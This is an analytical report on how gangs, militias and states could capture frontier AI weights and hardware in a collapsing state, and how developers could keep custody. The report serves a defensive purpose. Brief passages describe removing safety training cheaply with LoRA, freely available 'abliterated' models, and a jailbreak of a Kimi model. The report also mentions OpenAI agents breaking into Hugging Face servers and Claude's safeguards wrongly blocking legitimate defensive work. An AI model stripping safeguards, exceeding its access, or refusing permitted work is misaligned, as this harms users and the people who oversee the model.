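Large 4 uses about a quarter more parameters at each step, which would reduce the number of simultaneous users to about 100. That is still optimistic, because it relies on a manufacturer's best results and the official version leaves little working memory. A few dozen is a safer estimate. These users could be people typing questions or agents, which are copies of the model that carry out long tasks on their own. Several hundred people could share the same server because they spend most of their time reading and thinking, while an agent may occupy its place around the clock.

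A gang would have little reason to capture a server just for the text it could generate, because that much text is cheap to buy. Mistral AI charges $2.10 per million tokens of output. A server running nonstop at 4,000 tokens a second would generate about 346 million tokens a day, which would cost a customer about $700. The Apple computer's daily output would cost less than $3.

### Running, adapting and training

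A captor with readable weights could run the model as it is, adapt it to a new purpose, or use the captured accelerators to train a new one. The table compares the requirements for a model the size of Mistral Large 4, excluding cooling.

| Task | Hardware | Power | Diesel per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a heavily compressed copy for one user | One desktop computer with 512 GB of memory | Under 0.5 kW | About 3 liters |
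| Run the official version for a few dozen users | One server with 8 accelerators | 10 kW | 65 liters |
| Adapt it by training a small addition | One to four servers | 10–40 kW | 65–260 liters |
| Adapt all its parameters | At least 15 servers | 150 kW | 1,000 liters |
| Train a new model | About 375 servers | 3.8 MW | 25,000 liters |

Adapting a model means continuing its training on new examples, to make it better at a particular task or to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Changing every parameter takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer must also track how each one should change. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari et al., 2020) counts 16 bytes per parameter for a common method. For 1.05 trillion parameters, that is 16.8 terabytes, or the combined memory of 15 servers.

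Many people avoid this cost by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added numbers. Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *LoRA* and reported that it cut the memory needed to adapt OpenAI's GPT-3 by two-thirds. Lermen and colleagues (2023) used it to undo the safety training of a Meta model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Doing the same to a model 15 times as large would cost more, but anyone who could run the model could still do it. Teaching a model a new skill is harder because somebody has to supply good examples.

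Training a new model is a much bigger project. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 accelerators, according to Lautier, and its predecessor on 3,000 H200s, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. Three thousand accelerators fill 375 servers, which draw 3.8 megawatts. Generating that much power would take most of a tanker of diesel every day, and training usually lasts weeks or months. The captor would also need training data, and engineers who can prepare it and notice when a run is going wrong.

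During training, the accelerators also have to work as one machine. They constantly exchange updates and wait for one another, so the network between them matters almost as much as the chips. Running a model requires far less communication with the outside, because only the questions and answers have to travel. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference to enforce a treaty. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world, which would be enough to answer users but not to join a larger training run. War damage could limit a captured site in much the same way. If its internal network or its links to other sites were broken, separate servers could still answer questions.

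These requirements may fall over time. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a CNAS forecast that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability will fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. A captor with a few dozen servers might then train what takes thousands of accelerators today. But by then anyone could probably download a better model, unless governments or companies had stopped releasing models with the skill the captor wanted.

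### How often large clusters break down

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours. Meta's engineers traced roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and accelerator faults alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total. The run still made progress more than 90 percent of the time. Software regularly saved the model's state and restarted training from the last saved point, and the engineers needed to intervene heavily only three times.

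A second study from Meta, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* by Kokolis and colleagues (2024), covers two older clusters. Jobs on 1,024 accelerators ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure, compared with 47.7 days for jobs on eight. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a 3,000-accelerator cluster would have about nine failures a day at the 1,024-accelerator rate, or between one and two a day at the rate of the Llama 3 run.

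The same interruption rates would be less of a problem for a captor who only wants to run a model. At the Llama 3 rate, a server with eight accelerators would go about 260 days between interruptions. Even at the higher rate from Kokolis and colleagues, it would go nearly seven weeks. Most interruptions would need only a restart, and a captor with several servers could use parts from one to repair another.

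Permanent damage is harder to estimate. If every accelerator fault in the Llama 3 run had been permanent, about 10 percent of the accelerators would have been lost within a year. The chance that all eight accelerators in a server lasted the year would then be 43 percent (0.9⁸), and a server with only seven could no longer hold the official version of Mistral Large 4. The true rate of permanent damage was probably lower, because resetting an accelerator often clears a fault. But Meta had clean air, steady cooling, spare parts and technicians, and a captured site might have none of them.

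Unsteady power would be a particular problem for training, because a site's demand can jump within moments when thousands of accelerators pause and resume together. Meta's engineers reported swings of tens of megawatts, large enough to strain an electricity grid. Much smaller swings could cause improvised generators to trip or damage equipment. A foreign army with its own engineers might repair the supply and bring in the accelerator makers' technicians, but taking the accelerators home would probably be easier.

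### What accelerators are worth outside their racks

The value of a looted accelerator depends on its form. NVIDIA sells the H200 as an air-cooled card for servers with standard slots and as a module for specially designed servers. The card draws up to 600 watts and the module up to 700. Modules exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second across a whole server. Cards reach that speed only within linked groups of two or four, and the groups exchange data with each other at 128 gigabytes a second. Eight looted cards could probably still run a large model, but more slowly than eight modules in their own server.

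A loose module will not work on its own, but repair shops may buy one. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced NVIDIA chips, one of which handled up to 500 chips a month. These shops have the boards to test a module and customers who need replacements.

A complete air-cooled server is the most practical thing to steal. NVIDIA's weighs about 130 kilograms, so a few people can load it onto a truck, and it can run in any room with enough power and cooling. A liquid-cooled rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne and needs coolant from the building's pipes. Only a modern data center can use such a rack, so the newest accelerators have the fewest potential buyers even though they are the most valuable.

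### What smuggling cases reveal about buyers

Sellers of AI servers have had little trouble finding buyers, unlike the Russian uranium thieves of the early 1990s. The main reason is that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, where demand is high. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. The co-founder pleaded not guilty. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

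On October 1, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. Prosecutors accuse him and unnamed partners of using false paperwork to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government. It also reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of NVIDIA's B300.

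In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in an earlier, more crudely concealed scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators. Prosecutors said workers in an American warehouse had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025.

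In one purchase, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 accelerators for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. That is roughly $280,000 per server. If each weighed as much as NVIDIA's own H100 server, the order would have weighed about 3.5 tonnes and fitted on one truck. Looters could not expect the full price, since their servers would be second-hand, perhaps damaged, and without a warranty. But even at a tenth of that price, the truckload would bring in $760,000, a great deal of money for an unpaid guard or a small militia.

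The buyers in these cases wanted working computers and already had data centers, or had customers with data centers. Some may not have needed to smuggle anything. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Looted servers could enter the same trade, perhaps through a dealer who did not ask where they came from.

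According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 to convince an American export inspector that the real ones were still in storage, when they had already gone to China. An inspector who only counts machines at a data center recovered after a collapse could also mistake dummies for real servers. Checking serial numbers or switching the machines on would be more reliable.

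A smuggled server may come without repairs, replacement parts or official support. This is a bigger problem for a militia with one server than for a large Chinese buyer with access to independent repairers. These technical problems partly support NVIDIA's description of smuggling as "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", but the company has an interest in saying so, and billions of dollars in alleged sales suggest that many buyers disagree.

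None of these cases resembles looting very closely. The accused allegedly bought new equipment from manufacturers under false pretenses and relied on banks, shipping companies and ports in functioning countries. Looters in a collapsing state would have no export officer to deceive, but they might also have no open port or safe road. They would most likely sell to a dealer in a neighboring country, who could supply false paperwork and ship the servers on.

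## How criminal groups, militias and states could acquire models, and what they would gain

Looted servers would probably reach new users through dealers with trucks and false papers. Readable model weights could reach them more directly, because the few employees who can copy the weights may already have all the access they need. A gang could pay one of those employees, and a militia could occupy the building where they work. A foreign government could offer them jobs, or seize a data center on its own soil. What these groups would gain depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of models anyone can download.

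### Criminal groups: purchase, extortion and resale

A gang that wanted a frontier model would do best to buy it from an insider, who can get around encryption that would stop a burglar. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI's staff training includes a scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground. The company has also warned that outsiders, including competitors and state-sponsored spies, may offer employees money or try to seduce them. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. A criminal middleman could also offer employees money.

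A company can catch an insider quickly when both it and the police are functioning normally. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after it was planted, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. The company traced the device to an engineer, fired him and called the FBI, which arrested him. Early checks found no sign that he had taken weights, and Mint reports that prosecutors charged him only under a law against secret recording. If the state collapsed, a company might not search its offices for such devices, and it might have no law enforcement agency to call.

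A collapse would also make engineers cheaper to bribe. Those at the leading companies have high salaries and valuable shares, so a gang would struggle to outbid their employers today. If the shares became worthless and the banks closed, some foreign cash or a seat on an evacuation flight might be enough. Hardship drove most of the lone employees who stole Soviet uranium, and they had been much less well off than these engineers even before the Soviet collapse.

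The gang would then have to make money from the file. It could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid, but the developer could never be sure that the gang had deleted every copy. A developer whose home country had collapsed might also have no money to pay. Extortion would work best if a gang seized a data center abroad while the developer's headquarters survived.

To resell stolen weights, a group would need buyers to trust that they were real. In November 2026 a criminal group called The Gentlemen claimed to have stolen data from Nvidia, and on December 3 another group, Inc Ransom, claimed to have 650 gigabytes of the company's files. Nvidia said it had found no indication of a break-in. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026), researchers suspect that Inc Ransom repackaged the first group's archive. Potential buyers of stolen weights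 would have similar doubts. The seller could let them question the model, but a dishonest seller could secretly pass their questions to the developer's real service through a hijacked account. If the collapse had taken that service offline, this trick would fail and a demonstration would be more convincing.

Buyers of nuclear material had the same problem. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) describes how al-Qaeda fell for scams while looking for bomb material in Sudan in the mid-1990s. The scams involved radioactive waste and "red mercury", a supposed bomb ingredient. Sellers could be deceived too. In the late 1990s an Italian smuggling ring found buyers for a fuel rod that had disappeared from a reactor in Kinshasa, but the buyers were undercover police.

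### Aum Shinrikyo's shopping in Russia

The best-documented case of a private group trying to buy weapons in a collapsed superpower is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a nuclear war that only his followers would survive. In March 1995, cult members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Unlike most gangs, Aum sought catastrophe rather than profit, so its case is better evidence of what money can buy than of what a typical criminal would try.

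Aum Shinrikyo's chief buyer, Kiyohide Hayakawa, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995 and spent 180 days there, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). He helped buy a Soviet-made military helicopter, which passed through Japanese customs in 1994. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, met Russia's vice president and the speaker of its parliament. According to RAND's 2005 study, Oleg Lobov, the head of Russia's Security Council, reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from the cult. Lobov admitted meeting its members but said they had duped him.

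Investigators found that Hayakawa's papers included a question about how much a nuclear warhead costs and several prices, one of them $15 million. The Senate staff could not tell whether he had discussed these prices with a seller. Russia's nuclear energy minister declined to meet Aum's Moscow branch. RAND suggests that Russian officials may have suspected the cult of working for a foreign intelligence service, or feared the consequences of passing nuclear technology to a foreign religious group. The cult's contacts may also have been too weak for such a deal.

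Aum even had a follower on the staff of the Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow laboratory that reportedly held hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium. Senate staff confirmed the follower's employment on a visit, but there is no sign that this person ever supplied any uranium. A sympathizer without access to the material is of little use. Most of the thousands of people who work for a large AI company similarly lack access to the model weights, so a gang could easily bribe someone who couldn't supply them.

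The cult also lacked the skills to carry out its plans. It recruited more than 300 scientists by promising unlimited funds and original research, but RAND describes many of them as second-rate and found none who was clearly a nuclear physicist. Its biological program had millions of dollars and a leader who had studied virology at doctoral level. Yet Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult sprayed large volumes of material around Tokyo without, as far as is known, making anyone ill. Members who accidentally exposed themselves also stayed well. Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation is that the cult never obtained a harmful strain.

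Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons program, said that such work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Rosenau concluded in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many had alleged. Bleek partly agrees but blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept. A model with expert knowledge might help a group catch some of the mistakes that amateurs overlook. Aum's failure is therefore less reassuring about a group that has such a model, although that group would still lack laboratory practice.

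Aum was much better at computing than at making weapons. Within a few years of the subway attack, the group was prospering by writing software. In 2000 Japanese police discovered that companies linked to it had written programs for major corporations and government bodies, and that members had broken into classified networks to gather information about nuclear sites in several countries. These skills are much closer to what a group would need to run a stolen model, so Aum's failures with weapons are poor evidence that a similar group would fail to run one.

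### Militias: Islamic State and the cobalt in Mosul

A militia could get a model by holding a data center while the servers were still running and some staff remained. It would have to find out what the building contained, then supply and defend the site long enough to use or sell what it had taken.

In June 2014 Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and it held parts of the city for about three years. It seized three military bases, hundreds of millions of dollars in bank vaults, munitions factories and university laboratories, according to a Washington Post report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. The city also had two old cancer-treatment machines containing cobalt-60, a highly radioactive metal. *How ISIS Nearly Stumbled on the Ingredients for a 'Dirty Bomb'* (Warrick and Morris, 2017) describes the cobalt as locked in a storage room on a college campus.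 A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Cobalt 60 Sources in Mosul* (2017) estimated that the two cobalt sources could give a fatal dose to a person one meter away within two to four hours. The institute, a private research group, learned of them in 2015 and warned the American and other friendly governments. Searchers eventually recovered both sources intact. The institute published nothing until the cobalt was safe.

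Nobody knows why Islamic State left the cobalt alone. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the group probably did not know about it, and wonders whether hospital and university staff had kept it secret. Other possible reasons are that the metal was dangerous for inexperienced people to handle, that the group wanted something more destructive, or that its leaders were busy elsewhere. According to News Nation's *Know how ISIS nearly got hold of ingredients*, Iraqi officials said the machines had not been used for years because they lacked parts. If so, fighters searching the city's working hospitals would not have found them.

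Islamic State had some technical ability. International investigators concluded that it used sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon, in Syria in 2015. Ignorance is therefore a more convincing explanation than incompetence for why the group left the cobalt untouched, though its leaders may also have considered using it and decided against it.

A militia's ignorance would protect an AI site less well than it did in Mosul, where the secret apparently lasted for three years. A large data center is hard to miss, and the press may have reported who owns it and what it is for. Staff could still conceal which machines hold the weights, and in a building that serves many customers, most of the technicians may not know this themselves. But a single defector from the team that does know could tell the militia.

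A militia holding a data center would also be an easy target, because the site cannot move. An American-led coalition bombed Islamic State throughout its occupation of Mosul. Bombing a captured data center would destroy the copies of the weights stored there, but not any already moved elsewhere. The militia would therefore have good reason to copy the weights quickly and sell them, or to demand a ransom for the site, as the RSF reportedly tried to do with Sudan's telephone networks.

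If the militia kept a model for itself, it could run a single server on the diesel that a few trucks would use. A group that governs a city might want the model's help with medicine, repairs, translation and propaganda as well as attacks. Free models can already do much of this, so the militia would gain most from the few tasks that only the captured model could do. The model might be worth far more to a rich foreign buyer.

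### States as buyers: the Kh-55 cruise missiles

Ukraine inherited more than a thousand Kh-55s, Soviet air-launched cruise missiles that can carry a nuclear warhead roughly 3,000 kilometers. Smugglers shipped six to China in early 2000 and six to Iran in mid-2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Admits Missile Transfers*. None had a warhead. Ukrainian prosecutors put the total at 18 missiles, 12 of them for Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, Iran Missile Sales Confirmed*.

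The sellers seem to have relied on false paperwork. Hryhoriy Omelchenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament, alleged in a letter he gave to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the leaders of the armed forces had falsely listed 20 missiles as destroyed. The sellers then showed Ukraine's security service false documents naming Russia as the buyer, and the service approved the export. Russia was a believable destination because Ukraine had agreed in 1999 to send it some Kh-55s, and eventually sent 582. According to the letter, Iranian customers paid a company in Cyprus $13.5 million, mostly under a sham contract for gas turbines. Ukrainian specialists later went to Iran to help service the missiles.

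Officials reported that Ukraine had destroyed another 483 missiles by May 2001. The 12 smuggled missiles were about 1 percent of the declared total, close to the loss rate Dick Cheney had imagined for Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991. The Jamestown Foundation's *Under Kuchma, Ukraine Sent Missiles to Iran and China* credits a change in the security service's leadership with blocking an attempt to sell 14 more missiles in 2004, which suggests that the controls depended heavily on who was in charge.

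Ukraine was poor and corrupt at the time, but it had not collapsed. It still had an army, an export agency and a president, Leonid Kuchma. Omelchenko accused Kuchma of approving the sales, but prosecutors denied that the state was involved. Official cover can make a theft easier, because real stamps and export licenses let goods cross a border openly. A government that was losing control could similarly certify that a company had erased its weights while a foreign buyer held a copy.

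A defense lawyer claimed that the buyers had received "rubbish" because the Kh-55 missiles dated from 1987, had a service life of eight years, and lacked parts and the technical documents needed to use them. American officials told the Arms Control Association that they worried less about anyone firing the missiles than about what Iran and China could learn from them. In 2015 Iran displayed the Soumar, a cruise missile that many analysts believe is based on the Kh-55. If they are right, Iran took about 14 years to go from buying the missiles to displaying its own version. A state that already had a data center might be using readable model weights within weeks of buying them.

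States could make better use of a model than gangs or militias could. A government that bought a dangerous model would usually guard it, because all nations, Hendrycks and colleagues argue, have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists. But its own insiders could still sell the model, just as A. Q. Khan, the main architect of Pakistan's nuclear program, profited by selling nuclear technology abroad.

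### States as employers: sheltering the engineers

A government could also take in the engineers who built or ran a model. It would have to pay and protect them, but it would not need to smuggle anything, and giving refuge to people from a collapsing country would look humane. The Soviet Union gained from German scientists in this way after the Second World War. Some worked at the laboratory in Sukhumi, although many of the scientists had little choice about going to the Soviet Union.

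A job offer can also lead an employee to steal AI secrets. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing such secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the indictment dates the start of the thefts to 2021, shortly after a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. Andrew Grotto, a former White House official, explained that whoever obtains stolen AI code can reuse it quickly, but needs more resources to build chips from stolen designs.

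Engineers and weights are more useful together than apart. An engineer who knows a closed model's private software can get a stolen copy running and help build its successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them. American AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so a collapse in the United States would send some engineers home even if no government recruited them. Most would be looking for safety and work, but they would have valuable knowledge whether or not they meant to pass it on.

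### Seizing a foreign-owned data center

If the United States collapsed but a country hosting an American data center did not, that country's government could take over the site. It would have police to surround the building, a power grid to run it and courts to make the seizure look lawful. It might present the takeover as protecting an abandoned asset. Any administrators who were its citizens would face consequences if they refused to help.

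Unlike looters, the host would also have a working grid, so it could keep the servers on for months, with readable weights still in their memory, while specialists looked for a way in. If the owner's home country had collapsed, the owner might have nobody left to erase the keys from abroad and no government to punish the seizure.

Russia set a recent precedent in 2022, when it kept hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft worth roughly $10 billion after Western sanctions ended their leases. Unlike in a collapse, the owners' home countries were functioning normally, but the owners still could not send anyone to collect the aircraft. Russian airlines then had trouble getting spare parts and official maintenance, but they kept most of the aircraft flying by using middlemen and taking parts from other planes. A host that seized a data center might keep it running in much the same way.

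Outsiders cannot easily tell which frontier weights such a seizure would expose, because the leading developers do not list the buildings that hold them. Cloud companies do list the regions where customers can use particular models, and for leading closed models these have included regions in Europe, Asia and Australia. These lists are only a rough guide, since a provider may send a request from one country to machines in another, and the customer cannot see where the request was processed.

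The next foreign sites will be much larger. If a server with eight accelerators needs about 13 kilowatts including cooling, the 200-megawatt first stage of Stargate UAE could power about 15,000 servers, or 120,000 accelerators. Mistral used 3,800 to train Large 4. Nothing suggests that the UAE plans to seize the site, but a government that seized one this large would get any weights stored there and enough compute to train its own models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has and how capable its systems are.

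They also expect rival powers to sabotage AI projects that threaten them, by cyberattack or even by missile, so a host that seized a large site could become a target. It would have to weigh that danger against distillation, an easier way to get similar abilities while the American models stayed online. American agencies allege that the six Chinese companies they accuse of distillation may have acted with their government's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026).

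### How long a captured lead would last

A stolen closed model gives its holder an advantage only until an equally good open-weight model appears. In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Companies have since released new models of both kinds, so the gap may have changed by the end of the year.

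The gap also varies by task. According to CBS News, the Chinese developer Moonshot acknowledges that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top American models overall, but claims that it beats two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A developer may also have an unreleased model that is better than any that outsiders can test, and stealing it would give a lead of more than four months.

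Open models would normally match a captured model with a four-month lead in about four months. A catastrophe could prolong the lead by slowing the people who build open models. Suppose the captured model is L months ahead, and progress on open models falls to a fraction f of its old pace for H months before recovering. If f × H is at least L, open models catch up during the slowdown, after L ÷ f months. Otherwise they catch up after H + L − f × H months. For example, if all progress stops for 36 months and then resumes at the old pace, a four-month lead lasts 36 + 4 = 40 months.

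| Pace of open models for 36 months | A 4-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half | 8 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 28 months |
| A tenth | About 36 months | About 39 months |
| Stopped | 40 months | 43 months |

The lead lasts for years only if progress nearly stops everywhere. If a war crippled only the United States, Chinese developers could keep working on open-weight models, although they might advance more slowly without American models to distill. A very severe pandemic or a war between several major powers would be more likely to stop progress everywhere, but even then research might continue without new chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better techniques halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, 36 months of research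 would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 23.

After three years without progress, the captured model would still be only four months' worth of improvement ahead of the public ones. This lead would matter a great deal if a dangerous skill had first appeared during those four months, and very little if the public models already had it. But the holder would have had three years to learn to use the model, remove its safeguards and combine it with other tools. Under normal conditions, a better public model would appear before most of that work was finished.

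### Why the gain might still be small

Public models may already be good enough for most of the harm a gang or militia would want to do. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells AI security, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, which no longer refuses requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models for the search term "abliterated". Mindgard also got an older Kimi model to ignore its safeguards and produce dangerous information. The company profits from concern about such weaknesses, but anyone can easily find abliterated models.

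A stolen model adds little for a criminal who can already use a free one to write fraudulent messages or malware. It would add more on difficult tasks that it usually completes and the best free model usually fails, such as finding a serious, unknown flaw in widely used software. The four-to-seven-month gap that the AI Security Institute found on cyber tasks suggests that such tasks exist. For biological weapons, Aum's experience suggests that a lack of practical skill may hold a group back even when it has good advice.

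Surviving governments and companies may also have better models than the thief. A developer that lost one site would probably still have its weights at others and could keep improving them. Defenders could then use a stronger model to find and fix the flaws that the stolen one might exploit. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. It used open-weight models because Claude's safeguards had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. But a hospital or water company in a collapsed country might have nobody to install a fix.

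Captured hardware would wear out, though perhaps too slowly to prevent harm. If 10 percent of accelerators failed permanently each year, which is the pessimistic reading of Meta's failure records, each would have about a 70 percent chance of still working after 40 months. A single server needs all eight of its accelerators to run the official version of Mistral Large 4, and the chance that all eight would still work is only 6 percent. A captor who started with two servers and could move parts between them would have about a 98 percent chance of still having eight working accelerators. Heat, dust and unsteady power would lower these odds.

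Fuel could run short first. Running one server on a generator for 40 months would take about 79,000 liters of diesel, which might be scarce and which hospitals would want too. The captor could save most of it by switching the server on only when needed. A copy of the weights on a disk needs no fuel, and if the server broke down, the copy would still work on any suitable machine found later. As long as progress elsewhere had stopped, the model would be no more out of date than when it was taken.

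## Measures to keep custody during a collapse

Once a thief has a readable copy of a model's weights, the owner can do little about it. Measures to keep custody must therefore work before anyone copies the file, and most must be in place before the crisis begins.

### Moving and concentrating the weights

Each additional site that serves a model gives thieves another chance to steal the whole file. Suppose each site independently has a 5 percent chance of falling in a crisis. The chance that at least one falls is 5 percent with one site, 14 percent with three (1 − 0.95³) and 40 percent with ten. But a developer with one site has a 5 percent chance of losing its own model, compared with 1 in 8,000 with three. It could avoid most of both risks by running the model at one or two sites and storing encrypted backups elsewhere, with the keys in a different country from the backups.

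These figures are too optimistic for sites in the same country, because a developer could lose several of them at once in a civil war. A developer with ten buildings in one failing state may be little safer than a developer with one, and it has to guard all ten.

Accelerators differ from weights in this respect. Spreading 100,000 of them evenly over ten equally risky sites does not change the owner's expected loss, but it limits a captor of one site to 10,000. That is still more than the 3,800 that Mistral used to train Large 4.

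Concentration also creates an obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues object to proposals for a single American project in a desert compound because satellites could easily spot it and a rival could attack it first. They estimate that burying the site would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They recommend remote locations for large data centers so that an attack would not endanger a city. In a collapse, a remote site would probably attract fewer looters, but food, fuel and replacement staff would have to come from farther away.

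*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is more favorable to concentration. It proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together at facilities with extensive security controls. If the allies built these facilities in more than one country, one partner could keep custody after another collapsed. But the partners would have to agree beforehand on who could move or erase the weights.

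A developer with a good connection can send its weights abroad within hours, as Ukraine did with its state records on a larger scale. It could not evacuate its hardware as quickly. If the first stage of Stargate UAE used 15,000 air-cooled servers of 130 kilograms each, they would weigh 1,950 tonnes, or about 100 truckloads. The owner would have to leave most of them behind and make them unusable instead.

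Deciding when to leave may be the hardest part. A developer that leaves early loses customers and may offend the host government, which could forbid the transfer or seize the site, but waiting may mean losing its network connection or its staff. The developer could reduce the temptation to wait by choosing a trigger in advance, such as an official warning that foreigners should leave the country.

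### Erasing the keys or preserving the model

Erasing the encryption key before a site falls is an easy decision if the developer has a safe copy of the model elsewhere, because a false alarm would then only interrupt service for some hours or days. The decision is much harder if the headquarters is about to fall and has the only remaining key.

The owner has to weigh the harm that a captor might do against the cost of erasing. Let *p* be the chance that a captor gets a readable copy if the owner does not erase the key, *H* the harm that would follow, and *C* the cost of erasing it. Erasing is worthwhile if:

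p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If *H* is $10 billion, roughly the damage from NotPetya, and erasing the key costs $10 million in lost business, the owner should erase it once *p* exceeds 0.1 percent. If erasing the key destroys the only copy of a model that cost $500 million to train, the threshold rises to 5 percent. Nobody knows the right value of *H* for a frontier model, but a safe backup lowers the threshold at any value.

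A company acting in its own interest would probably wait too long, because it pays *C* while most of *H* falls on other people. A government could correct this by ordering the erasure or promising compensation, but only while it still had the authority and the money.

An erase command would also create a security risk, because a hacker who gained control of it could destroy a company's models or demand a ransom for leaving them alone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how rival states might corrupt a project's weights to sabotage it, and an erase command would make such sabotage easier. Requiring approval from several people in different countries would reduce the danger, but they might be unable to reach one another in time.

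Another option is an automatic lock, which could delete the site's local key and shut down its servers unless headquarters renewed the site's permission every day. Headquarters would still have its own key, so a broken cable would interrupt service without destroying the model. But a site that often lost its connection would have frequent outages, and its managers might turn off the lock to avoid them.

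Gunmen could threaten staff to prevent the erasure of the weights, or punish them afterwards. Staff would be safer if they had no power to stop or reverse the erasure and the gunmen believed this. Announcing this arrangement publicly might help convince the gunmen, and might discourage some groups from seizing the site.

Emergency destruction has often failed. When North Korea captured the American spy ship USS *Pueblo* in January 1968, the crew burned papers and smashed equipment but could not destroy everything, and North Korea obtained cipher machines. John Walker, an American naval officer, was meanwhile selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union. The Soviets are widely believed to have examined the captured machines, which would have given them access to both machines and keys. A foreign state could similarly buy encrypted disks from a militia and the key from a former administrator. An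 owner that has lost its disks should therefore still destroy any keys it does not need.

The argument for preserving a capable model is that it could help survivors in a damaged country with medicine, repairs and engineering, and nobody might be able to train another for years. Open-weight models weaken this argument, because survivors could use a slightly older model that thousands of people already have. Losing the preserved model would hurt survivors more if public models were far behind, but a stolen copy would also be most dangerous then. The best compromise is probably to store an encrypted copy in a stable country and split the key among people in several others, though a global catastrophe might leave no country stable enough.

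### Keeping the staff paid, housed and protected

The Nunn–Lugar program is only partial evidence for paying custodians, because its main achievements concerned weapons and storage sites. Hardship led to most of the early uranium thefts, which is better evidence for paying custodians.

A closer precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded in Moscow. From 1994 it paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly to keep them from working for states that wanted weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to tell how many would otherwise have done so. Paying the right people was also difficult. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed projects in a related Department of Energy program and found that more than half of the scientists paid had never claimed any experience with such weapons.

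An AI developer would have fewer people to pay. If a site needed 200 guards, technicians and administrators at an average of $150,000 a year, wages would total $30 million a year, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. Delivering the money would be harder if the banks had closed, so the developer could prepare by opening foreign bank accounts for staff and storing cash, food and fuel at the site. It could also offer staff a large bonus, payable in another country once the site was safely handed over or shut down.

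Money alone would not keep people at work if their families were in danger. Some American grid operators lived at their control centers during COVID-19, but they expected to go home to a functioning city. In a civil war, a developer would have to house its staff's families too or move them to safety.

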